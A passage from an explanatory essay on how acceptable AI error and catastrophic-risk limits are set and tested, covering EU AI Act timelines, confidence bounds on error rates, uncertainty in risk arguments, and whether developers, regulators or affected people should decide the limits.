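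Neither article gives a number, which allows for different uses but leaves the provider to judge first what error rate is acceptable. With an error floor, the provider still couldn't truthfully declare a rate below the floor, and would have to show that other controls make the remaining errors acceptable. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover errors implied by the floor. That argument looks weak, because abstention, database checks and limits on use are design choices too.

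These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

### Estimates close to the limit

A test shows that a system meets an error limit only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the limit. A common mistake is to compare the best estimate with the limit instead. If the pension fund tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions and finds 8 wrong dates, the estimated error rate is 0.8%, below the fund's limit of 1%. But the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%, so the test doesn't show that the chatbot meets the limit.

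A rule that accepts any estimate below 1% would pass a chatbot whose true error rate is exactly 1% about 46% of the time, and one whose true rate is 1.2% about 24% of the time. If a developer tested four versions once each, all with a true rate of 1.2%, the chance that at least one would pass is 67%. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the fund should accept at most 4 errors in 1,000.

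For catastrophic risks, most of the uncertainty lies in the argument and not in the sample. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, and thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. That is 100 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. On this reasoning Anthropic was right to raise its rating when it became less certain, even if its central argument hadn't changed. Axios quotes the company as less confident about Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

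### Developers, regulators or the people at risk

Developers set most of these limits today. The best argument for letting them do so is that they know their models and can revise a limit that turns out to measure the wrong thing. If a legislature had written today's saturated tests into law, it would now be enforcing limits that don't distinguish one model from another. Even thezvi, who criticises companies for changing their rules, accepts that rules sometimes have to be loosened, because rules that could never be loosened would have to be lax from the start.

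A developer profits from releasing a model and can move a limit as the model approaches it. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds, after Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. thezvi expects any frontier company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should have to make real sacrifices before they do so. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that policies often leave unclear who has the final say.

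Legal backing for company policies only partly answers this question. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state is then enforcing a limit that the developer wrote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also define catastrophic risk differently from the document the company wrote to meet legal requirements, as OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

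Those who want regulators to decide argue that the harm falls largely on people outside the company. A common limit would also keep cautious developers from losing business to careless ones. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not committing alone to the standard it recommends for everyone. But regulators depend on developers for most of the evidence, and binding rules can arrive slowly, as the EU's postponement shows. Governments can also intervene without setting a general limit. In June 2026, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Case-by-case approval can be quick, but it leaves the next developer without an error rate to design for.

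The third view is that the people exposed to a risk should decide whether to accept it. This works well when they can refuse. A pension fund could ask its members whether they would accept 1 wrong date in 100 in exchange for an instant answer at midnight, and those who wouldn't could phone the office. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that people accept perhaps 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. If that is even roughly right, a developer can't apply the error rate its users accept to bystanders. But nobody can opt out of a pandemic or a failed power grid, and requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto any system. For such risks, the people exposed can decide only through representatives, which returns the decision to legislatures and regulators.

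The dispute is easier to settle as two separate questions. The first is how much harm is acceptable, which is a choice about values, and a developer's expertise gives it no special authority there. The second is how low a system's error rate must be to stay within that limit. This is a technical question that the developer is usually best placed to answer, with outside reviewers to check. Aviation roughly follows this division, with public authorities setting the target and manufacturers showing how they meet it.

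*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it estimates the risk. This order matters because a developer that first learned its model's error floor and then set the tolerated rate just above it would never find that the two conflict.
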